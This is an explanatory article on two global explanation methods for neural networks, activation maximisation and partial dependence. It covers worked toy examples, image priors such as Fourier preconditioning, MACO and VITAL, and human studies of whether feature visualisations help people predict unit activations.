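# Activation maximisation and partial dependence: two ways to ask what a deep network has learned overall

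## What does it mean to explain a whole network?

Activation maximisation and partial dependence are two methods for describing what a neural network has learned. In activation maximisation, a researcher picks one part of a network and searches for the input that makes it respond most strongly. In partial dependence, a researcher sets one input feature to the same value throughout a dataset, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this at other values to draw a curve. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make complex models understandable. Much of that field deals with single predictions, such as why a bank's model turned down one applicant, while these two methods describe a model's overall behaviour.

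Partial dependence, the older method, was proposed by Friedman (2001) in *Greedy Function Approximation* for interpreting models built from many small decision trees. He added that it would work on any "black box" predictor, including neural networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* to show what the parts of a network beyond its first layer compute.

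Surveys tend to cover the two methods separately. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), for example, lists partial dependence among the tools for classic machine learning and describes activation maximisation under image networks. But Friedman's remark about black boxes also holds for deep networks, so a researcher can apply both methods to the same network and compare the results.

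### A trained network as a function

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed function that uses arithmetic to turn input numbers into output numbers. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) writes this function as f, which takes d input values, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns one score. One example in the paper is a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its age and ingredients, such as cement, water and blast furnace slag.

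The function is a chain of simpler functions called layers, each of which works on the numbers that the layer before it produced. A basic layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The usual choice today is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. For a unit in the first layer this gives

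activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b).

The activation is the value the unit takes for a given input. The weights w and the bias b are parameters, which training sets and which stay fixed while the network is being explained.

In convolutional networks, a common design for images, "unit" usually means a channel, which is a small pattern detector that slides across the image and produces a response at every position. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) averages these responses across positions, so that each channel gives one number per image. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that turns the network's input into one number, including weighted combinations of neurons. By that definition, the network's final score is also a unit, and activation maximisation and partial dependence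 both work on hidden neurons as well as on that score.

Two computations recur throughout the subject. A forward pass computes the output from an input, layer by layer. A backward pass applies the chain rule from a chosen value back to the input and produces the gradient, which gives the rate at which that value changes as each input coordinate increases. Training also uses backward passes, but it computes the gradient with respect to the parameters and uses it to update them. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes activation maximisation as the same procedure as training, except that it adjusts the image and keeps the trained weights fixed.

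### One prediction or the whole model

Samek and colleagues took one concrete mix that their network had rated as weak and split the prediction into contributions from each input. Low cement content and below-average age had lowered the score, and a large quantity of slag had partly offset this. This is a local explanation, which explains why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs. For the concrete network, activation maximisation applied to the output score searches for the mix that the network would rate strongest, while partial dependence shows how the predicted strength changes, on average, as the cement content increases.

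Global and local explanations serve different purposes. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) contrasts knowing which features govern the formation of galaxies with knowing why a lender rejected a particular loan application. Global explanations help with scientific understanding and detecting bias, while a person affected by a decision needs a local one. Neither kind can replace the other. Samek and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring input helps little with a case near the decision boundary, where we need to know which features pushed the score up or down. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the converse example that income alone may explain the decision on one loan applicant but explain little about the model across all applicants, if the model's outcomes depend on how income combines with other features.

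The same gradient can produce both local and global explanations. Simonyan and colleagues took a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and computed how the score of a class changes with each pixel. For a given photograph, a single backward pass produced a map of the pixels to which the score was most sensitive, which is a local explanation. For a global explanation, they started with a blank image and changed it step by step to raise the class score, while penalising extreme pixel values. This produced an artificial picture of the class that was not based on any particular photograph.

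Not everyone classifies activation maximisation as global. *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) lists it under local methods, whereas *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists feature visualisation, the images that activation maximisation produces, under global ones. The global label fits better, although the confusion is understandable because the result is a single input. The method isn't given a particular case to explain, and it aims to show that no permitted input excites the unit more than this one, which is a claim about every permitted input. That claim is limited, though, because it leaves open how the unit behaves below its peak.

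*Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, concludes that a model with more than a handful of parameters is probably too large for a person to hold in short-term memory all at once. If so, every usable explanation of a whole deep network is a summary that leaves out detail.

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a statistic of a function: it reduces a complicated function to something small, as a mean reduces a large dataset to one number. It must also be clear what intuitive question the statistic answers. The paper argues that many popular explanation methods fail this condition, because several methods that all claim to measure which features are "important" give very different answers. Activation maximisation and partial dependence are clearer, since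 "where is the maximum?" and "what is the average at this value?" are exact questions. Even so, readers can mistake the result for the answer to a similar question. The paper notes that people often misread the p-value, a far simpler statistic, as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

### What each method needs from the model

The methods also differ in how much access to the model they require. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines "black-box access" as the ability to send inputs and read outputs, and "white-box access" as full access to weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access lies between them and may include the activations of inner neurons. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to being able to crash-test a car, and access to the weights to also being able to inspect every component.

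Partial dependence on a model's output requires only black-box access. *Methods Overview*, a chapter from the same textbook, calls such methods model-agnostic, meaning that a user can replace a tree-based model with a neural network and draw the same kind of plot. Activation maximisation as Erhan and colleagues defined it requires gradients, which in practice means access to the network's internals. An outside auditor who can only query a company's model could therefore compute a partial dependence curve but not run the standard form of activation maximisation. The auditor would need a dataset to average over, however, and the curve would depend on the dataset chosen. Activation maximisation in its basic form needs no data, only a limit on the input's norm.

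### Both methods on one small unit

A unit with two inputs is enough to show what the methods return. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where x₁ and x₂ vary independently and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The unit has three parameters: two weights of 1 and a bias of −1. Its possible inputs fill a square.

In activation maximisation, the toy unit's maximising input is (1, 1), where both inputs are at their upper limit and the activation is 1. Without limits on the inputs, the sum x₁ + x₂ could grow indefinitely and there would be no maximum. The answer is easy to see for this unit, but in a deep network one has to search for it, usually by following the gradient, and that search can fail even on the toy unit. Where x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, the gradient is (1, 1), so each step raises both inputs equally. Where the sum is less than 1, the activation is flat at zero, so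 the gradient is also zero and a search that starts there cannot move. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by maximising the sum that enters the nonlinear function, because that sum has a nonzero gradient everywhere.

For partial dependence on x₁, hold x₁ fixed and average the activation over all values of x₂. Take x₁ = 0.5. The unit stays silent while x₂ is below 0.5, which is half of the time. Over the other half the activation climbs evenly from 0 to 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The overall average is therefore 0.125. At a general value of x₁ the unit is active for a share x₁ of the possible values of x₂, and its average activation on those is x₁/2. Multiplying the two gives the curve, and integration confirms it:

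PD(x₁) = ∫₀¹ max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) dx₂ = x₁²/2.

The curve starts at 0, bends upwards and reaches 0.5 when x₁ = 1. By symmetry the curve for x₂ is the same.

Both results are correct, but each leaves out a lot. The point (1, 1) doesn't show that the unit outputs zero on half of all inputs, or that its average activation over the whole square is only 1/6. Activations near the maximum are rare, with only 0.5% of inputs producing one above 0.9. Very different functions can also have the same maximum at the same point. The product x₁x₂ and the unit max(0, 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 19) both reach their maximum of 1 there, but the first is above zero almost everywhere and the second is zero on 99.5% of inputs.

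The partial dependence curve has a different blind spot. It rises smoothly, but for no single value of x₂ does the activation follow it. With x₂ fixed at 0.3, say, the activation stays at zero until x₁ reaches 0.7 and then climbs in a straight line. With x₂ fixed at 0.8 the climb starts at 0.2. The effect of x₁ depends on the value of x₂, which is what statisticians call an interaction, and averaging blends all those sharp corners into one gentle bend. The function

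g(x₁, x₂) = x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 − 1/6

has no interaction whatever, and its two partial dependence curves are identical to those of the toy unit. Its maximum is 5/6 and not 1, so here the other method would expose the difference. Friedman was open about the limitation. A collection of such plots, he wrote, "can seldom provide a comprehensive depiction" of a model, though it often gives helpful clues.

### Three ways for a network to be large

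The toy example has two inputs, one unit and three parameters, and in real networks these counts grow at different rates. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, describe a network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and one output. It has 201 units and 11,301 parameters. Doubling the width of both hidden layers gives it 401 units and 42,601 parameters, but still ten inputs. Image networks also have many inputs, since even a 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels.

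More parameters generally mean more computation for each forward and backward pass, which slows both methods. Activation maximisation needs a separate search for each hidden unit, so extra units add to its work, but they do not add to the number of partial dependence curves for the model's output. Each extra input adds one curve, and many more plots if one also wants to see pairs of inputs. Extra inputs also enlarge the space that activation maximisation has to search.

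## How does activation maximisation build the input a unit responds to most?

Activation maximisation treats the search for a unit's preferred input as an optimisation problem. If a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, the aim is to find

x* = argmaxₓ [ a(x) − λR(x) ],

the input at which the expression in brackets is largest. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the input becomes less plausible, and the number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With λ at zero, only the activation matters.

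No formula gives x* for a deep network, so researchers climb towards it in small steps:

1. Fill x with random numbers, which for an image looks like television static.
2. Run a forward pass to find the activation.
3. Run a backward pass to find the gradient with respect to x.
4. Move x a little way along the gradient: x ← x + η∇ₓ[a(x) − λR(x)], where η is the step size.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the activation levels off or after a fixed number of steps.

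*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps for every image. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so generating one image takes roughly as much computation as training the network on 1,000 examples.

### A unit with an exact answer

A linear unit with two inputs and weights (3, 4) computes a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so, like the earlier toy unit, it has no maximum unless x is bounded.

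Suppose the input vector has length at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a weighted sum cannot exceed the length of the weights times the length of the input. The weights (3, 4) have length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the activation cannot exceed 5. It reaches 5 only at x = (0.6, 0.8), the input of length 1 that points in the same direction as the weights, where 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

The loop reaches the same answer. If it starts at (0, 1), where the activation is 4, and uses a step size of 0.1, the first step leads to (0.3, 1.4). Shrinking that back to length 1 gives about (0.21, 0.98), with an activation of 4.54. The next two steps raise the activation to 4.79 and 4.91. Erhan and colleagues used this procedure on images, rescaling after each step to the average length of the images in their dataset. They also pointed out that for any unit in the first layer, the best input is proportional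 to the unit's weights. Researchers could already display those weights as pictures, but deeper units have no weights directly on the pixels.

The best input depends on the type of bound. Replacing the fixed length with a penalty of λ(x₁² + x₂²) gives a best input of (3, 4)/(2λ), which has the same direction but a length that depends on λ. If x₁ and x₂ may instead each take any value from 0 to 1, the best input is (1, 1) and the activation is 7. This input no longer shows that x₂ affects the activation more than x₁ does.

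In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, and the climb may end on a local maximum, which is higher than its surroundings but not the highest point overall. Erhan and colleagues checked for this by starting from nine random images for each unit. They were surprised that most runs for third-layer units produced roughly the same pattern and similar activations. However, their networks had only three hidden layers and worked on small greyscale images. When runs disagree, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. Averaging is the riskiest option because a blend of two images that activate a unit may not activate it at all.

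### Choosing what to maximise

In a convolutional network, the target can be a channel's response at one position or its total response across the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used the total response for most of their images in *Feature Visualization*. They also described a target for a whole layer, the sum of its squared activations, which was the basis of the DeepDream images that Google researchers published in 2015. Zhu and Cangelosi extended the channel target to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a list of numbers. They treated the numbers at the same place in every patch's list as a channel.

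The target can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes a vector v that stands for a concept such as "boat" and maximises

f(x)·v / ‖f(x)‖,

where f(x) is the list of activations in one layer. Dividing by the length of f(x) means that an image gains nothing by raising all activations together. Only their proportions count. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used a simpler combination, the sum of the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction. Others now target the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions.

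For a classifier, researchers have to choose between a class's score and its probability. The network first computes a score s for each class, often called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(s_c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

If three classes each score 5, each has a probability of one third. Raising the first score to 8 lifts its probability to 0.91. Leaving it at 5 and lowering the other two scores to 2 gives the same probability, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An image that maximises the probability of "dog" may therefore contain little that looks like a dog and a lot that counts against other classes. Simonyan and colleagues maximised scores rather than probabilities for this reason. They also tried maximising probabilities and found the images less distinct.

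Olah and colleagues also preferred scores but were less sure why they work better, suggesting that softmax may be harder to optimise through. They expected probabilities to work well when a strong model of natural images constrains the search. *DEXTER* (2025) fits that expectation, as it makes its images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and maximises the logarithm of the class probability.

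### Why unconstrained search produces noise

On an image network, the basic loop usually produces a picture full of fine, speckled patterns that hardly anyone could recognise, even though the unit responds to it very strongly. Olah and colleagues found that carefully tuning the step size did not help. After many steps, some of what the unit normally detects appears, but the speckle dominates.

One reason activation maximisation can produce images that look like static is the number of pixels. Suppose a linear unit takes a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight is invisible to the eye, but the small gains from all 50,176 pixels together raise the activation by about 5. The change looks like static because the signs of the weights vary from pixel to pixel. The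 same effect underlies adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

The network's design also adds a pattern. Many convolutional layers are strided, meaning their filters move several pixels at a time. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the pixels between them under only one. The backward pass then tends to give neighbouring pixels gradients of alternating size, which makes a checkerboard in two dimensions. Olah and colleagues considered strided convolutions and pooling layers, which merge neighbouring responses, an important part of the problem, but they did not claim to explain it fully.

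The speckled image is a correct answer, because the unit really does respond to it, but it tells us little about how the unit behaves on photographs. Even with constraints, an optimised image can produce a much stronger response than natural images do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the predicted response to the optimised image was about four times as high as the response to a portrait photograph.

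Researchers therefore add an image prior, which is anything that keeps the search close to natural images. They are then looking for the plausible image that excites the unit most, rather than the input that excites it most overall, so the result depends on how the prior defines "plausible".

### Penalties and blurring

The earliest priors were simple penalties. Simonyan and colleagues penalised extreme pixel values by λ times the sum of the squared pixel values. At each step, this penalty shrinks every pixel towards zero by a fixed fraction, so a pixel keeps a strong value only if the gradient keeps pushing it away from zero. Their network took images with the average training image subtracted, so zero stood for that average, and they added the average back at the end to get a viewable picture.

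A size penalty limits contrast but cannot tell speckle from shape. Compare two rows of eight pixels:

- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1
- 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1

Both rows have a sum of squares of 4. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, is 7 for the first row, which has seven jumps, and 1 for the second, which has one. If the penalty squares the differences, a gradual ramp from 0 to 1 over the eight pixels scores only 1/7, so the penalty favours soft transitions over sharp edges. Olah and colleagues described this as the general weakness of penalties on fine detail, since they suppress real edges along with the noise.

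Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. Suppose the gradient adds the same amount g of some pattern at every step, and the blur then keeps a fraction b of the total. The pattern's strength settles at gb/(1 − b), which is 99g for a broad shape with b = 0.99 and g for fine speckle with b = 0.5. A bilateral filter, which smooths flat areas but leaves edges sharp, reduces the damage to real detail. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such techniques and obtained clearer images than earlier work.

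Penalties are still used, usually alongside other priors. *SALVE* (2025) penalises both pixel size and total variation. A penalty can also carry an assumption about what the images should look like. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), for example, adds a small penalty on absolute pixel values to get dark backgrounds.

### Random shifts and rotations

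Another approach is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each forward pass. The search then maximises the average activation over many of these small changes.

Randomly shifting the image works against speckle because speckle depends on exact alignment. If a checkerboard of single-pixel squares moves sideways by one pixel, its light and dark squares swap places, so a pattern that raised the activation now lowers it. Over many random shifts, the gains and losses tend to cancel. An eye or a wheel hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so its effect on the activation stays about the same.

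Olah and colleagues published their full settings. At each step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, and cropped off the padding. *SALVE* and *Probing the Probes* use similar sequences. The technique assumes that the unit would still detect its feature after these changes. If a unit responds to a texture one pixel wide, the image built for it will not show that texture.

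### Searching in Fourier space

The Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of striped waves. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail. In their search, Olah and colleagues adjusted the waves instead of the pixels, and rescaled them so that the high-frequency ones changed more slowly.

Scaling a wave by a factor s multiplies its change at each step by s². Suppose the search controls a number z, and the strength of the wave in the image is s times z. If the gradient on the wave is g, then by the chain rule the gradient on z is sg. A step of size η changes z by ηsg, which changes the wave by ηs²g. With s = 1 for a broad wave and s = 0.1 for a fine one, the fine wave moves 100 times more slowly under the same gradient. The rescaling is essential, because plain gradient ascent would follow the same path with equally scaled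 waves as with pixels.

This technique, known as preconditioning, changes the path of the search and so which local maximum it reaches. Unlike a penalty, it does not change which images are maxima. Olah and colleagues also separated the colour channels, which are strongly correlated in photographs, and ran 2,560 steps per image. They could not tell whether their method only sped up the search or also steered it towards more natural images. Activations kept rising as they added steps, which suggests that the searches stopped before reaching a maximum.

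The method became the standard baseline, but it did not work well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more high-frequency content than photographs. The researchers had not seen this in older networks such as VGG, and reported that no number of random transformations fixed it in modern ones.

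That finding complicates comparisons between networks. Zhu and Cangelosi ran a Fourier search on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more diffuse and abstract. They attributed the difference to the way transformers combine information from the whole image. A prior that works less well on transformers would also produce unclear images, and we cannot tell from the pictures alone which explanation is right.

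### A learned image generator

Instead of describing natural images by hand, one can train a second network to produce them. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turned a list of numbers y, called a code, into a realistic picture. They then searched for the code that maximised

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

The gradient passes from the unit back through the picture and the generator to the code, while both networks stay fixed. The search can only reach pictures that the generator can produce. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within its typical range for real photographs.

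The results were far more lifelike than earlier ones. To test how much of this came from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them for the first network, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the pictures for the third. They used the same generator for all three. The images for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, false colours and blur respectively, so the generator had not forced its own layout, colours or sharpness onto the results.

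In another experiment, they looked at why some classes gave odd pictures, such as a school bus at the edge of the frame or patches of fur in place of a dog. Only 2% of the school bus photographs in the training data showed the bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps. When they moved the standard views of five such classes into classes of their own and retrained the network, the new units gave whole buses and standing dogs, so the odd pictures had reflected the training data.

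These experiments are good evidence about layout, colour and sharpness, but not about every detail. Nguyen and colleagues argue that photographs cannot show whether a lawn mower unit also responds to grass, whereas grass in a synthetic image makes it more likely that it does. But a generator trained on photographs may have learned to draw grass around mowers, so the grass could come from the generator or from the network being studied. Image quality also fell when the network being studied had a different design from the one used to train the generator.

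Recent systems use diffusion models in a similar way. *DEXTER* searches for a text prompt from which a fixed diffusion model produces an image that activates the chosen unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies activation maximisation to features inside diffusion models. It starts the search from an image already steered towards the feature. Gradient ascent finds local maxima, so this starting point also acts as a prior.

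### Fixing the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues wanted clear images from modern networks without a generator. Each wave in the Fourier description has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. People recognise objects mainly by phase, because it determines where edges and shapes appear. The method, called MACO, therefore sets all magnitudes to their average over a large set of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

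x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}), with r fixed and φ free,

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. This halves the number of values to optimise. High-frequency noise can no longer build up, because the amount of fine detail is the same as in an average photograph. The method needs no penalty weight λ and only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

Fel and colleagues tested the images on six other classifiers. For images made from a vision transformer, one of them, VGG16, recognised the intended class in 50% of MACO images and 30% of images from the older Fourier method. For images made from a convolutional network, the figures were 90% and 20%.

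MACO constrains the image less than a generator does, but it is still a prior. Fel and colleagues noted that a unit may depend on features that natural magnitudes rule out, including spurious ones that a developer would want to know about. For instance, if a classifier relied on a faint, regular texture left by one brand of camera, MACO could hide it.

### Matching real images instead of maximising

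The most recent of these methods changes the objective. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, argue that maximisation encourages repetition, because an image with twenty dog faces may activate a "dog" unit more than an image with one. They therefore look for an image whose internal activations resemble those of real images.

To visualise a class, VITAL uses 50 random photographs of that class. To visualise a unit inside the network, it uses the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph. For each channel, it sorts the responses at all positions by size and averages the sorted lists over the 50 photographs or patches. It then adjusts a new image until the image's own sorted responses match these averages.

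Suppose a channel responds with 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the new image, and the reference list is 0, 2 and 4. The method pairs the largest response with the largest reference value, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, which gives the targets 4, 0 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference between responses and targets, which is 1 here. The method compares sizes and ignores positions, so it doesn't constrain the layout of the image. An image with twenty dog faces would produce too many high responses, which would raise the loss.

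This can add irrelevant details to images for units inside the network. If an ear detector's top-activating patches often include grass, the new image will too. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study. Small penalties on pixel size and total variation remove the remaining noise. A class image takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, and an image for an inner unit takes two to three minutes.

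Görgün and colleagues tested class images from ResNet50, a convolutional network. The network assigned 99.9% of VITAL's images to the intended class, but only 29% of MACO's and 21% of those from the Fourier method. Methods that maximise a class score can produce such low figures because an image that scores highly for one class can score even higher for another. The figures may also depend on the settings. Fel and colleagues got much better results from MACO on a related network. Yamauchi and colleagues, also using ResNet50, got much better results too: MACO images built from the six most influential neurons led the network back to its original prediction 92% of the time.

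A constrained search can fall short of a unit's maximum. For each of 90 inner units of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared synthetic images with the 50 real images that excited the unit most. Images from MACO and the Fourier method, which both maximise activation, excited the units less than the real images did, so in these runs a scan of the dataset would have found stronger inputs. VITAL's images excited the units slightly more than the real images did, although its objective does not include activation.

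VITAL's clear images need careful reading, however, because the loss in its standard form for classes doesn't include the class score. The class affects the result only through the choice of photographs, so the image shows what typical photographs of the class look like to the earlier layers. When Görgün and colleagues added relevance to the class images, the picture for a type of mushroom shrank to the cap and the part beneath it, which were apparently what the network used. They describe a trade-off between images that people understand easily and images that are faithful to the network's reasoning.

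### What a strong prior costs

Olah and colleagues placed all these techniques on a scale. At one end is the search with no prior, which produces adversarial noise. At the other is a search through a dataset for the real images that activate the unit most. This always gives natural pictures but cannot separate what the unit detects from what merely appears alongside it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that searching a dataset also takes a lot of computation, because the network has to process many images. Penalties and random shifts lie nearer the no-prior end, and learned generators nearer the dataset end.

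Fel and colleagues measured the trade-off along this scale by removing parts of MACO one after another. They recorded the images' class score and their FID, a distance that is lower when generated images are more like real ones.

| Version of MACO | Class score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| Without the mask that hides unimportant areas | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| Also without random cropping | 8.18 | 299.2 |
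| Also without added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |

Together, the two random transformations cut the score by more than half but made the images more natural, so the most natural image is not the one the unit responds to most. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with their generator, a unit's activation had no correlation with how recognisable its image was. They chose the settings that gave the best-looking images, which is reasonable if the goal is a readable picture but favours pictures that match what people expect to see.

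The corruption test in *VITAL* shows most directly what a prior contributes. Görgün and colleagues added photographs from other classes to the reference set. With 20 such photographs, a separate image-recognition model classified 47% of the generated images correctly, down from 67%. The network under study was unchanged, so the drop came entirely from the references.

A prior built for photographs may also be wrong for other kinds of image. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, applied activation maximisation to networks that classify medical scans and concluded that its simple form was not enough to give visual insight. A network's accuracy could rise while the images generated from it became harder to interpret. He then designed constraints based on regularities in medical images.

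For these reasons, an optimised image means little without a description of its prior. It also helps to know how strongly the image activates the unit, and how that compares with the real images that activate it most. If a clear image produces only a low activation, its appearance may come more from the prior than from the unit.

### Several images for one unit

A unit may respond to many different inputs, but a single image shows only one of them. A classifier's "dog" unit, for example, should respond both to a close-up of a dog's face and to a whole dog seen from the side. The simplest way to find more of these inputs is to repeat the search from other random starts. Carloni found that this randomness could reveal different aspects of what a unit had learned. Other researchers have started the search from different real images, or grouped the training images by their activations and made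 one picture for each group.

Olah and colleagues optimised several images together and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For images x₁ to xₙ, the objective becomes

Σₖ a(xₖ) − μ Σ_{k≠m} cos(G(xₖ), G(xₘ)),

where μ sets the weight of the new term. G(x) is a table with an entry for every pair of channels in a layer. To fill in an entry, one multiplies the responses of the two channels at each position and adds up the products. The table therefore records which patterns occur together, but not where. The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions, so the search lowers the penalty by using different textures and shapes. Moving the same object to another corner gains almost nothing.

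In one case, a single optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set of optimised images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, but all shared a fur texture, which suggested that the unit detected fur instead. Real images supported this second interpretation. Those that excited the unit included one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

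Diversity terms can also mislead. Olah and colleagues found that they sometimes added unrelated details, such as eyes, and did not separate images into natural categories. For a unit that responds to balls, a diversity term is not guaranteed to put footballs in one image and golf balls in another. Grouping real images first tends to give cleaner divisions, but it only covers what the dataset contains.

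Some units, which researchers call polysemantic, respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. Olah and colleagues found a channel that responded to cats, foxes and cars. Görgün and colleagues separated the kinds of input by grouping the image patches that activated a unit most strongly and running VITAL on each group. They found that one channel of ResNet50 responded to both burritos and the bodies of dogs, and another to submarines, bottles of lotion and a songbird called the bulbul. For channels like these, MACO had produced single images that activated the channel strongly but mixed the unrelated subjects.

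## Do the synthesised images help people predict what a unit does?

Feature visualisations are made for people to look at, so researchers can test them by asking whether they help people predict a unit's activations. A participant sees some images that explain a unit, then chooses which of two new images activates it more. Researchers check the choice against the unit's actual activations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* proposed tests of this kind, in which people predict what a model will compute. They are stricter than asking whether an explanation looks convincing, since someone can like an image and still predict the unit's response wrongly.

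Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of the trials and guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2,

so k = 2a − 1. An accuracy of 75% then means that the participant knew the answer half of the time. People can also be half sure, so this is only a rough conversion.

The two new images alone may let people do better than guessing, so a good study includes a baseline group that sees no explanation. It should also include a group shown real photographs that strongly activate the unit, since these are the main alternative to synthetic images.

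### Synthetic images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such test on units inside a network. The units were channels of GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two new images were always photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly. Participants saw them beside nine reference images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The reference images were either other photographs or synthetic images made with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues.

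In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with no reference images. By the conversion above, they knew the answer about 64% of the time with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. With photographs, they also answered 3.7 seconds faster on average and felt surer of their correct answers. A second experiment with 23 people found a wider gap, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more.

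The second experiment also tested whether inexperience could explain the result, but people who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who did not. In the first experiment, accuracy was only slightly higher on channels picked for being easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

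One objection is that the task favours photographs, because participants have to judge other photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is a fair answer if the aim is to predict activations, but the task does not test the usual argument for synthetic images, which is that they isolate what causes a response. A participant can pick the right dog photograph without knowing whether the unit detects eyes, fur or snouts.

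### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel of the same network and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch was placed where it reduced the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a unit detects eyes rather than whole faces should be able to do this.

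The researchers recruited 50 people online for each of five conditions. Every participant answered 18 main questions. The two lead researchers also took the test to estimate how well a motivated expert could do.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
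| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Among the online participants, only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. The synthetic images therefore helped a little, and photographs helped just as much. The group without references still beat chance, probably because some patches covered obviously important things. A rule that always chose the copy whose patch hid the less varied area, such as plain sky, was right 63% of the time without using any information about the unit.

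Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how often two participants gave the same answers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.14 among people who saw synthetic images and 0.33 among those who saw photographs, so the synthetic images were more open to personal interpretation.

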